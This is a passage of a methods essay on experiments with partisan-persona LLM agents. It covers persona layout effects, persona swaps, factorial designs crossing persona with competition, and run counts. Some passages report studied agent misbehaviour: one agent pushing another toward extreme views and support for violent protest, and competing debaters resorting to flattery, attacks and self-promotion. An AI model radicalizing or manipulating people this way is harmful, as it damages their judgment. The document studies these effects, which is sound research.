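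The game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, found that GPT-5.2 pairs cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullet list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). Each average comes from 30 runs. The follow-up also gives figures for a persona laid out as a table.

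| Model | Change in cooperation, bullets instead of prose (points) | Change in cooperation, table instead of prose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The personas have the same meaning but differ slightly in wording. The prose version mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bullet list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". That extra emphasis could have made the agents less cooperative. With GPT-5.2, however, the table produced nearly as much cooperation as the prose, even though its phrases are almost exactly the same as the bullet list's, so the layout itself must matter for that model. With Gemini, the bullets and the table gave almost identical results, so the change of wording may be the cause.

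Testing the agents separately would not have predicted these results. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Against these programs, switching GPT-5.2 from prose to bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27 points, far less than when two agents played each other. Switching from prose to a table changed it by an average of 59 points against the programs but only 1 point between agents. This may be partly because agents playing each other were told that their opponent was a model with the same kind of prompt. A persona that seems to have little effect in a solo test can have a large effect in a group, and vice versa.

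The follow-up also includes a social network, which is closer to the study of partisan personas. It had 100 agents with fixed views on regulating AI, who posted and replied for 15 rounds. The researchers gave each agent's profile either as bullets or as prose. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same kind of action in both layouts 99.7% of the time, but they directed it at the same agent only 55% of the time. Prose increased the share of interactions with agents who held other views by 5.2 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prose lowered that share by 7.4 points. So the same change of layout made one simulated society more mixed and another more divided. (The bullet version gave each agent's view as a number with a key, and the prose version put it into words, so here too the layout wasn't the only difference.)

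Other small design choices can also matter, but the evidence on them is less settled. In their first paper, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents interacted more with their own side when shown ten posts instead of five, while how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, which used the same model, the activity rate had an effect but the number of posts made almost no difference. Describing the Prisoner's Dilemma in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, but didn't raise any other model's by more than about 2.

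### Planning the deletions and rewordings

These results suggest that experiments on partisan personas should test several versions of the persona instead of one. Three partisan statements that can each be present or absent make eight combinations. Testing all eight in two layouts, on three models and with ten seeds, would take 8 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 480 runs. If that's too many, the experimenter can keep the full persona, the three single deletions and the version with all three deleted, which reduces the total to 300. Choosing the versions from solo questionnaires alone would be risky, given how differently Ye and colleagues' agents behaved when they met.

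Apolitical material of equal length can replace a deleted statement, as with neutral personas. The soccer test shows that agents may sort themselves by apolitical details, so both parties should get the same mix of replacements. Also running a version that deletes the statement without replacing it would show whether length matters.

The persona's layout should be identical in every arm. If partisan agents get a bulleted profile and the comparison agents get a sentence, any difference in their behavior may come from the bullets. The experimenter can repeat the comparison in a second layout and check whether the difference between the full and reduced personas is still there. The size of that difference may vary, so it helps to decide beforehand how much variation would still support the conclusion.

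Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are meaningful in the situation under study from changes that should be irrelevant to it. Switching between bullets and prose is clearly the second kind. Ye and colleagues also list "Democrat" and "Left" as alternative wordings of one persona, which seems doubtful for American politics. Michailidis and colleagues' agents behaved very differently when they had an ideology but no party. A study that swaps these words should treat the swap as a change of content.

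Researchers should test each model separately, because an average could hide opposite effects like those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek in the social network. Adding content can also affect models differently. In Nudo and colleagues' study, adding a user's posts changed how closely most models kept to the user's politics but made little difference to the two Gemini models.

Removing the party label also leaves room for competition to widen the trait and follow gaps, which start at or near their maximum with the full persona. An experimenter who expects competition to polarize agents should include at least one version in which these gaps can grow.

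## Swapping personas between agents

A persona swap exchanges the personas of two agents and repeats the run. Unlike deleting or rewording a persona, it leaves the text of both personas unchanged. If one agent became more extreme in the original run, the repeat shows whether the extremity moves with the persona or stays with the agent.

### Two runs and four numbers

Suppose a Republican agent and a Democratic agent compete for votes, and the experimenter tells both that a poll puts the Republican ahead. In the second run, the experimenter swaps the two persona texts and changes nothing else, so the Democrat now leads. These results are hypothetical, and extremity runs from 0 at the midpoint of the scale to 100 at either end.

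| | Leading agent | Trailing agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Republican, 60 | Democrat, 40 | 20 |
| After the swap | Democrat, 58 | Republican, 44 | 14 |

The first run alone suggests a gap of 20 points, which could come from the party or from the lead. Averaging over both runs separates them:

$$\text{leading}-\text{trailing}=\frac{60+58}{2}-\frac{40+44}{2}=59-42=17$$

$$\text{Republican}-\text{Democrat}=\frac{60+44}{2}-\frac{40+58}{2}=52-49=3$$

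Most of the extra extremity came from the leading slot, which accounted for a difference of 17, while the Republican persona accounted for 3. The Republican led in the first run, so the two differences added up to 17 + 3 = 20. After the swap, the persona difference was subtracted from the slot difference, which left 17 − 3 = 14.

The lead was worth 16 points to the Republican (60 − 44) and 18 to the Democrat (58 − 40), so the average of 17 describes both fairly well. But the average would also be 17 if the lead were worth 34 points to one party and nothing to the other, so it's best to publish all four numbers.

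A difference of three points could easily be due to chance. The experimenter should repeat both arrangements many times, calculate the two differences for each pair of runs, and check how much they vary between pairs. The personas may also have differed by three points before anyone spoke, so the experimenter should do the same arithmetic on the change since the start.

### Which side and how far

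The same runs look very different when positions are signed. On a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right), the Republican scored +60 and then +44, while the Democrat scored −40 and then −58.

| | Average signed position | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | +52 | 52 |
| Democrat | −49 | 49 |
| Leading agent | +1 | 59 |
| Trailing agent | +2 | 42 |

In signed positions, the parties are 101 points apart and the lead makes a difference of only −1. In extremity, the lead accounts for 17 points and the party for 3. The persona determined which side an agent took, and the lead affected how extreme its position was.

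An experimenter who averaged only signed positions would conclude that the lead had no effect, because it pushed the Republican to the right and the Democrat to the left. Measuring only extremity would miss a Republican agent's move from +10 to −10, since both positions are equally extreme.

### What stays in the slot

A swap is only informative if the personas change places and everything else, including the base model in each slot and the speaking order, stays the same. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* tested all six orders of its Republican, Democrat and Neutral agents. Order significantly affected the average attitude scores in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly faded by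 the closing remarks, so order matters most in short debates.

The audience must stay the same too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side of a question to defend before a judge. They were much more likely to abandon their usual side when the prompt described a judge who would disagree with it. So if the voters changed along with the personas, a shift in position could be an attempt to please the new voters.

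The experimenter should assign the starting advantage, as with the poll in the example. A lead that an agent earns from votes during the run is an outcome, and it may not pass to the other party after the swap. Any text describing the advantage also has to stay in its slot, word for word. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested ten personas in three games that shared a structure but had different stories. Across 1,890 sessions, the story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. Those personas were learning styles unrelated to politics, but a line such as "you are fighting for survival" could plausibly outweigh a party label.

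The opponent is harder to keep fixed because a two-agent swap changes its persona too, even if its base model, instructions and place stay the same. The party difference of 3 therefore includes the effect of the opponent's persona. The scripted opponent described earlier avoids this. Alternatively, the experimenter can add runs with two Republicans and runs with two Democrats to see how each persona behaves when the opponent shares its party.

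### Rotating more than two personas

For example, four personas can fill four slots in a speaking order in 24 ways. A Latin square needs only four runs to put every persona in every slot once.

| Run | Speaks first | Speaks second | Speaks third | Speaks fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong Democrat | Mild Democrat | Strong Republican | Mild Republican |
| 2 | Mild Democrat | Mild Republican | Strong Democrat | Strong Republican |
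| 3 | Mild Republican | Strong Republican | Mild Democrat | Strong Democrat |
| 4 | Strong Republican | Strong Democrat | Mild Republican | Mild Democrat |

The simplest rotation moves each speaker along by one place and sends the last to the front. It also fills every cell once, but the same persona nearly always speaks just before the strong Republican. In the square above, each persona speaks immediately after each of the others exactly once. The four runs still don't cover every arrangement, so an effect that depends on the full order of speakers could distort the averages. Repeating the experiment with other squares reduces that risk.

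*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) rotated base models across a fixed set of personas on a simulated social network. This produces the same combinations of model and persona as moving the personas between models. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a biography and up to five old posts. The study ran 214 simulations, each with two models among 20 agents, three among 30 or four among 40. It then calculated how much of the variance in comments per post the base model and the persona each explained on its own.

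| Models in the network | Simulations | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested the predictions on held-out data, the base model's share stayed about the same in the networks of three and four models. The persona's share fell below zero with four models, meaning it predicted worse than a simple average.

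The increase from 10.2% to 31.7% may not come only from the number of models. Networks with more models also had more agents, and the four-model runs left out Gemma, one of the five models in the study. The two-model figure also depends heavily on which models are included. It falls to 2.3% without the runs that include GLM-4 and rises to 25.2% without those that include Magistral.

This study measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether any agent moved left or right, and its personas were not chosen for their politics. The results do show why a party's agent shouldn't always run on the same base model, particularly when agents compete for comments or likes. In two of the mixed-model debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, the Republican ran on Llama 3.2 and the Democrat on GPT, and only the Neutral's model changed. Those two debates can't separate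 the effect of party from the effect of the model.

Rotation also doesn't stop some agents from posting more than others. Roytburg and Ippolito kept any model from posting much more than its share. When they removed that limit, GLM-4 wrote 74–83% of the posts, and in a three-model network it overtook gpt-oss-20b in engagement. Partisan agents that post more than their opponents could win likes in the same way.

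### Mirrored issues and audiences

A persona swap doesn't change the issue or the voters, so one party may have the advantage in both runs. If three of the five voters are conservatives, the Republican has the advantage whether it leads or trails. The experimenter can repeat both runs with three liberals and two conservatives, for a total of four runs.

Suppose the Republican is 10 points more extreme than the Democrat before the mostly conservative audience and 10 points less extreme before the mostly liberal one. The difference then depends on the audience. If the Republican is 10 points more extreme before both, the audience doesn't explain the difference, and the more likely cause is the persona or the way the model plays it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* has a design that suits this test. The model plays a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character, and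 the user can be any of the same three, so every character meets users who share its politics and users who don't.

Issues are harder to mirror than audiences. An experimenter could pair gun control with an issue on which the base model's default is closer to Republicans, but such issues may be scarce, and Taubenfeld and colleagues' four debate topics included none. Reversing the statement in half the runs partly substitutes for such a pairing by balancing the agreement bias described earlier.

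The side an agent argues may also move with its persona. In one condition of *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), the prompt gives a simulated user a political profile and asks it to take whatever stance follows. The paper notes that positions and political orientation can then remain intertwined. Swapping personas in this kind of design swaps the stances too. If the experimenter instead ties each side to an agent slot, the Democrat has to argue against gun control in one of the runs, and its moderate score may reflect the awkward assignment. Running both versions would show how much the assignment of sides affects the scores.

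### Swapping in the middle of a run

The experimenter can also swap the personas halfway through and let each agent keep its transcript. If an agent's position depends on the persona in its prompt, the agent should soon move to the other party's side. If its position depends on the conversation so far, the agent should stay near its old position.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, give a formula for a similar problem, in which one base model takes over a task from another and inherits its history. For a persona swap it becomes

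$$h=\frac{x_{\text{swap}}-x_{\text{new}}}{x_{\text{old}}-x_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{swap}}$ is the final position of the agent that changed personas, and $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are the final positions of agents in the same slot that had the old or the new persona throughout. Suppose agents that are Republican throughout end at +50, agents that are Democratic throughout end at −50, and an agent that changed from Republican to Democrat ends at −20. Then $h$ is 30/100, or 0.3, so the agent has moved 70% of the way to its new party's position. The formula is unreliable when $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are close together, because a little noise in either one then changes $h$ a lot.

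None of the studies described here swaps party personas between agents, but Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did a similar swap in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a simulated society of 50 others. They then exchanged either its persona or its written memories with those of 20 ordinary agents and gave saved copies of the agents a set of personality tests. Either exchange moved the ordinary agents about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one, and swapping memories moved them slightly further than swapping personas.

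In the running simulation, the history had far more influence. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent. An ordinary agent that kept its own persona but received the authoritarian agent's memories and conversation took no actions on the platforms for 24 hours. Without the exchange, it took 49 actions. In a wider set of six exchanges, persona and history had about equal effects on how active an agent was, but whether it posted publicly or sent private messages depended mostly on its history. These results come from one base model and a single authoritarian agent, and the experiments measured personality and activity. A party label might be harder to override with another agent's history.

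A high value of $h$ can be misleading because the transcript contains what the old persona made the agent write. If the agent's earlier turns include "As a lifelong Republican, I can't accept this", the model may continue in the same voice to stay consistent, which makes a new Democratic persona look weak. The model could also treat the contradiction as a change of heart and write a conversion speech, which would make the new persona look stronger than it is. Names cause a similar problem if the agent is Alex in the transcript and Taylor in the new persona.

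Plain labels such as "Speaker 1" help, and so does forbidding agents to announce their persona or describe themselves with a political label, as *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* does. The experimenter can also replace the first half of the transcript with a neutral summary. In Choi and colleagues' shopping, travel and web-search tasks, deleting the old model's reasoning from the history made the new model less likely to copy its habits, and summaries tended to reduce the copying further. If a summary also lowers $h$ in a political debate, the old agent's wording probably caused part of the effect, though this isn't conclusive because the summary may have dropped arguments as well.

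A control run should pause at the same point and give each agent its own persona again. Otherwise the interruption itself could cause some of the change.

### Removing the persona before the final questions

Another test leaves the personas in place until the contest ends, then deletes them and asks each agent for its position. The experimenter can save the agent's complete state and question several copies, as Alisch and colleagues did, without affecting the run. Suppose four copies of a Republican agent give these signed positions:

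| | With the transcript | Without the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona | +60 | +50 |
| Without the persona | +35 | −5 |

Deleting the persona from the copy with the transcript lowers its score by only 25 points, but this does not show that the contest gave the agent lasting views. The persona alone produces +50. The transcript adds just 10 points to that, but it adds 40 when the persona is gone, presumably because the model can work out the character's politics from its own speeches. If the score had fallen to −5 as soon as the persona was deleted, the position would have depended on the persona being in the prompt.

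Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, ran a version of this test on characters from books and scripts. They compared what a character did at 3,846 decision points with what the same model did when they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location and factual memories. The persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. This probably understates the persona's influence over a whole story, because the persona had already shaped the events leading up to each decision.

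Deleting a persona from the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model stops playing it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and sometimes lost its persona because of a software fault. When the persona was missing from the prompt, the model treated Paul as someone else in none of 20 sessions after a conversation full of references to the persona, but in 8 of 10 after a single automated status check. Restoring the persona at the final question fixed the problem in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

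The text an agent reads just before the final questions can therefore affect whether it keeps acting out a persona that has been deleted from its prompt. The same neutral wording should precede the questions in every copy, and a separate copy should answer a question such as "Who am I talking to right now?" Ordinary conversation isn't a good enough check. When Fraile Navarro asked that question of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered without the persona in their prompt, none identified itself as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents that had kept the persona.

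His results seem to conflict with the live exchanges by Alisch and colleagues, in which agents followed an inherited history despite having a different persona in the prompt. But Paul's conversation was his own, so the restored persona agreed with it, whereas the other agents had inherited someone else's. The studies also used different models, and one measured who the agent claimed to be while the other measured how it behaved.

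Models also appear to change roles quickly within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model read a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, and its internal signals for which statements are factual flipped back and forth with each side's turns. A partisan answer at the end of a debate may likewise reflect the role the model is playing at that moment.

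Announcing that the debate is over can also change the result. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, agents moved further from their mid-debate positions when the prompt asked for closing remarks than when the last round was like any other. Republican agents moved most, usually towards the Democrats. If only the copies without a persona get this announcement, it could cause a shift that looks like an effect of deleting the persona.

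### What a balanced pair leaves out

In the worked example, the Republican and Democratic personas differed by only 3 points of extremity, but both could still have had a large effect. Agents without a persona might have scored 10 in both slots, in which case each party label added more than 30 points. Or they might have scored 59 when leading and 42 when trailing, in which case the labels added nothing on average. A swap would give the same result in both cases: a difference of 17 points between the slots and 3 between the personas.

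The main limit of persona swaps is that they don't show how agents without a persona would behave. Swaps balance two personas against each other, but they can't replace a persona-free arm. Deleting the persona at the end doesn't create such an arm either, because the agent has already spent the whole contest as a partisan.

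## Crossing persona with competition in one experiment

An experimenter can measure the effects of persona and competition in one experiment by running agents with and without the persona and giving some of each kind a prize to compete for. Statisticians call this a factorial design because it tests every combination of the factors.

### Four averages and what they add up to

Let $Y(p,c)$ be the average outcome for a group of agents, where $p$ is 1 if the agents have a partisan persona and 0 if they don't, and $c$ is 1 if they compete and 0 if they have nothing to win. Suppose the outcome is extremity on a scale from 0 to 100, with these hypothetical results.

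| | Nothing to win | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | $Y(0,0)=12$ | $Y(0,1)=18$ |
| Partisan persona | $Y(1,0)=31$ | $Y(1,1)=45$ |

The role-play effect is

$$Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)=31-12=19.$$

Plain agents and partisan agents each have their own competition effect:

$$Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)=18-12=6,\qquad Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)=45-31=14.$$

The interaction effect is the difference between those two, 14 − 6 = 8.

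Comparing plain agents that have nothing to win with partisans that compete gives a difference of 45 − 12 = 33, which a careless reader might attribute entirely to competition. The four averages split it up:

$$33=\underbrace{19}_{\text{role-play}}+\underbrace{6}_{\text{competition}}+\underbrace{8}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Competition's share of the 33 points depends on how you count the 8 that appear only when an agent both has the persona and competes. Competition contributes 14 points if you add the persona first, but only 6 if you add competition first, in which case the persona contributes 27. It's safer to publish all four averages and say which agents a claim is about. In this example, competition made partisan agents 14 points more extreme and plain agents 6 points more extreme.

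Regression software can obscure this. If $p$ and $c$ are coded as 0 or 1, as here, and the model includes their product, the coefficient on competition is 6, the effect on plain agents alone. Some programs code them as −1 and +1 instead, and the same data then give a coefficient of 5, half the average of 6 and 14.

Analysing only the change since the start of a run misses most of the role-play effect, because the persona has already moved the agents by the first measurement.

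### Separating the rival from the audience

A contest for votes gives an agent other agents to talk to, an audience to please and a rival to beat. An experimenter can add these one at a time by using four levels of competition instead of two. In the hypothetical results below, the "together" and "rivals" rows repeat the averages from the first table, and the other two rows show new arms.

| Arm | What the agent has to gain | No persona | Partisan persona |
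|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing, and there are no other agents | 10 | 34 |
| Together | Nothing | 12 | 31 |
| Scored | A reward that rises with its own rating from voters | 17 | 39 |
| Rivals | A reward only if its rating beats the other agent's | 18 | 45 |

Both agents can do well in the scored arm, and neither gains if the other does badly. The rise from "together" to "scored" is therefore the effect of seeking approval, which is 5 points for plain agents and 8 for partisans. Having someone to beat adds another 1 point for plain agents and 6 for partisans, measured by the rise from "scored" to "rivals".

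Without the scored arm, the experimenter would attribute all 6 of the plain agents' points to competition, although 5 of them came from trying to please the voters. This matters in practice because a chatbot tuned on user ratings has an audience but no rival, and removing a leaderboard would have little effect on agents that were mostly seeking approval.

The scored and rivals arms should differ only in the reward rule. If agents in the rivals arm see both ratings, agents in the scored arm should see both too. The average reward should also be the same, so if the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets none, agents in the scored arm should get about 50 on average.

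Ma and colleagues compare cooperating agents with competing ones, with no condition in between. A language model rated each debater's proposals for exaggerated self-promotion, inflammatory tone, attacks on opponents and flattery. When agents had to compete, the combined score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasion topics and from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a correct answer. But the competitive prompt also threatens the loser with removal, so the effects of the threat and the rivalry can't be separated. Adding a fair judge, who gave scores and advice after each round, lowered the score on persuasion topics from 1.18 to 0.71 while the agents were still competing. Feedback alone can therefore change behaviour a lot, so it has to match across arms. However, the scores measured debating style, not political position.

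A reward for an absolute score may also have no effect. In the debates described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), one version of the prompt offered agents a payoff for being correct, but it did not appear to reduce how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. If the scored arm's results match those of the "together" arm, the agents may have ignored the reward, so the experimenter should ask a few copies what they stand to gain.

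### Studies that vary both factors in part

House auctions are one of the few settings in which researchers have varied personas and rivalry together. In *HARBOR*, Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025) had three agents bid on ten houses. Each persona was a type of buyer, such as a first-time buyer or a downsizing homeowner, and some of the houses suited each type. The researchers rotated the personas and ran each version five times. Profit below is a percentage of the most anyone could have earned.

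| Persona of the main agent | Its profit | Average profit of all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 27.7% |
| One that neither rival had | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| One that it shared with one rival | 26.8% | 26.5% |
| One that all three agents shared | 25.2% | 22.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a persona lowers an agent's profit because the agent chases houses that suit its character, and that profits fall as competition increases.

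The design doesn't fully separate these two effects. Jiang and colleagues increased rivalry by giving agents the same persona, so that they wanted the same houses. Agents without a persona never faced the stronger rivalry, and every version was an auction, so agents always had something to win. Offering fewer houses to the same bidders would have increased rivalry without changing anyone's persona. An election experiment would have the same flaw if it made a race more competitive by turning the Republican candidate into a second Democrat.

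In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), the persona and the incentive changed together. One debater was an "evidence-driven analyst" with truth as its incentive, and the other was a "values-focused ethicist" with persuasion as its incentive. Separating the effects of persona and incentive would also require an analyst whose incentive is persuasion and an ethicist whose incentive is truth.

### When the scale hides an effect or creates one

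Suppose a stronger persona puts partisan agents at 94 out of 100 without competition. Competition can then add at most 6 points, even if it would have added 14 to a milder partisan. If competition raises plain agents from 12 to 18 and these partisans from 94 to 97, the interaction effect is 3 − 6 = −3. The partisans had almost no room to rise, but the negative effect would make the persona seem to protect agents from competition.

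The experimenter can catch a ceiling effect early by counting how many partisan agents choose the most extreme answer when there is no competition. If many do, a milder persona or questions whose most extreme answers are harder to endorse will leave room for competition to push answers further.

An interaction can also depend on whether you count points or proportions. In the first table, competition raised extremity by 6 points for plain agents and 14 for partisans. As proportions, the increases are

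$$\frac{18}{12}=1.50\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{45}{31}\approx1.45.$$

Competition made both partisan and plain agents about 50% more extreme. The 8-point interaction therefore nearly disappears on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. Both scales describe the data correctly, so "partisans are more vulnerable to competition" is a weaker finding than it first seems. An interaction is more convincing if competition makes partisans more extreme and plain agents less extreme, because stretching the scale can't change the direction of either effect.

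Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results. Points suit a questionnaire with fixed endpoints, while logarithms often suit amounts of money, because a few huge answers can dominate the average.

### An influence experiment with matched controls

The interaction effect is a difference in differences. The experimenter subtracts each control from its treatment, then subtracts one difference from the other. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues used this approach in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (September 2026) to study how one agent can make another more extreme.

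The experiment used 3,309 agents built from respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Their personas cover age, work, religion, ideology and party, among other things. Each agent ran on the small model Llama-3.1-8B and talked with a partner for 30 turns. They discussed either a belief that mattered to the agent, such as the value of time outdoors, or one that mattered little to it, such as whether tea is more relaxing than coffee. For both kinds of belief, the partner either tried to make the agent more extreme or discussed the subject neutrally.

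Every five turns, the researchers gave the agent a questionnaire that stayed out of its conversation history. It measured how important the belief was, how much warmer the agent felt towards supporters than opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. For each measure $i$, the estimate is

$$\Delta_i=(R_i^U-R_i^C)-(P_i^U-P_i^C).$$

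$R$ is the average for the important belief and $P$ the average for the unimportant one. $U$ marks conversations with an influencing partner, and $C$ marks the neutral controls.

Influence raised all six measures above the control, even for beliefs the agents had cared little about. The effect on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. Influence had a larger effect for important beliefs on every measure, so $\Delta_i$ was positive throughout. Related beliefs moved along with the important one. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

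The controls are important here because an agent with a survey persona may give stronger answers simply from discussing a topic important to its persona. Subtracting $R_i^C$ removes that effect. Seckin and colleagues report that $\Delta_i$ was positive from the beginning and attribute this to the agents' stronger initial attachment to the important belief. But that attachment should be equally strong in the influenced conversations and their controls, so it should cancel. The early gap more likely means that the influence worked within a few turns or that the arms differed in some unintended way.

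The control may also have made the influence look stronger. The control partner was told to feel equally warm towards both sides and to be unwilling to give any time or money, and agents in the control may have copied this indifference.

The two kinds of belief differ in importance, but answers about the trivial ones may also have had less room to rise, because hardly anyone would go to war over tea and coffee, whatever a partner said.

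The experiment's main limit for studying competition is that every target had a persona, so it can't show the effect of role-play or what the same influence would do to a plain assistant. The targets also faced only persuasion, with no rival and nothing to win. The same arithmetic still applies if a partisan persona replaces the important belief and a contest replaces the influencing partner.

### Counting runs instead of agents

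Each of the 3,309 agents talked only to its own partner, so the researchers could reasonably treat the agents as separate cases. But in a simulated network or group debate, agents read each other's messages, so one angry early post can push everyone in a group of 20 in the same direction. The experimenter then has one unusual run rather than 20 independent observations.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the outcomes of $n$ agents in a run have an average correlation of $r$, they carry about as much information as

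$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent agents. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about 3. The simplest remedy is to average the agents in each run, so that every run contributes one number, and to compare runs. A larger group can make that number less noisy, but it doesn't replace more runs.

In *HARBOR*, one rival's profit rose from 24.6% to 32.4% when the main agent received a persona, while the other rival's fell from 24.1% to 23.6%. The first rival's change was more than twice as large as the main agent's. Either one agent's persona affected another's result, or five auctions were too few to give a stable average.

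Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how contact changes identical agents. In each run, eight copies of one Qwen model had to divide a public budget. In some arms, half the copies privately received one brief about the problem and half received another. In some arms, the copies talked for 30 rounds. The researchers measured how far each agent's answers drifted on a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

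Their design includes all four cells, but it uses a brief instead of a persona and conversation instead of competition. The last row below comes from subtracting their published figures.

| Effect on drift | Community grants | Job retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, without conversation | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Conversation, without a brief | +1.23 | +0.38 |
| Conversation, with a brief | +0.92 | +0.91 |
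| Interaction effect | −0.31 | +0.53 |

The effect of conversation on agents with a brief was almost identical in the two budget problems, but the interaction effect changed sign. With only three to eight runs per cell, the sign change could easily be chance, since an interaction is much harder to estimate than a simple difference.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of agents should count as one case. The advice is sound, but the drift is only indirect evidence for it. In another arm, agents with a brief wrote the same amount alone and still showed about three quarters of the drift. Agents that drift because of their own writing are still independent of one another. The stronger reason to count groups rather than agents is that agents who read the same messages are influenced by the same things.

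Published studies vary widely in how many runs they use. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), in which groups of models talk with no task or reward, uses three runs per condition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on single runs and uses 30, with confidence intervals calculated across them. A single run can mislead even when an effect is strong. In 86 of the 94 simulations by Roytburg and Ippolito that included the model gpt-oss-20b, every other model commented on its posts more than chance would predict, but in the other eight at least one model didn't.

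Three runs per condition are too few for an exact permutation test to reach the usual 5% significance level. The test's p-value is the share of all possible relabellings of the runs that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if the two conditions separate perfectly.

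### How many runs an interaction needs

The number of runs depends on how much the run averages vary. Let $\sigma$ be their standard deviation within a cell and $\delta$ the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% level, each of the two cells needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 8, this is 2 × 7.84 × 100/64 = 24.5, so about 25 runs per cell.

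An interaction effect combines four averages instead of two, each with its own noise, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. An interaction of 8 points needs about 49 runs per cell, or 196 in all. These are the requirements for the effects in the first table, with the same standard deviation:

| Effect | Size in points | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19 | 5 |
| Competition, partisan agents | 14 | 8 |
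| Competition, plain agents | 6 | 44 |
| Interaction | 8 | 49 |

(The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, so one or two extra runs are wise in the first two rows.)

Suppose the experimenter stops at ten runs per cell. The chance of detecting the effect of competition is about 88% for partisans but only about 27% for plain agents, so the most likely result is a significant effect for partisans and no significant effect for plain agents. Competition affects both kinds of agent, so it would be wrong to conclude from this result that it radicalizes only partisans. Supporting that claim would require a test of the interaction, which would have a power of only about 24%.

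Smaller effects require many more runs to detect. Detecting an interaction of 4 points takes 196 runs per cell, and detecting the single point that a rival added for plain agents in the table of four levels would take 1,568. For an effect that small, it makes more sense to report a confidence interval and state how large an effect it rules out.

Matching the runs can reduce the number needed. The experimenter draws one set of starting opinions, uses it in all four cells, and then draws another set for the next four runs. If the matched results have a correlation of 0.5, about 25 sets are enough instead of 49. A pilot study can estimate both the correlation and the standard deviation, though a pilot of three or four runs gives only rough estimates.

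### Steering prompts and agents that recognize the experiment

A balanced design can still give a false result if the prompts tell agents how to behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) sets out six requirements for simulations used to make claims about human society: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Of the 576 studies it reviewed, 91.1% failed at least one requirement.

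Minimal control means that a prompt should give agents the situation and the available actions, but not tell them to show the behaviour under study. An instruction violates this principle if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In one reproduction, deleting the original prompt's instruction to show confirmation bias lowered the share of agents who believed a piece of fake news from 56.1% to 32.8%.

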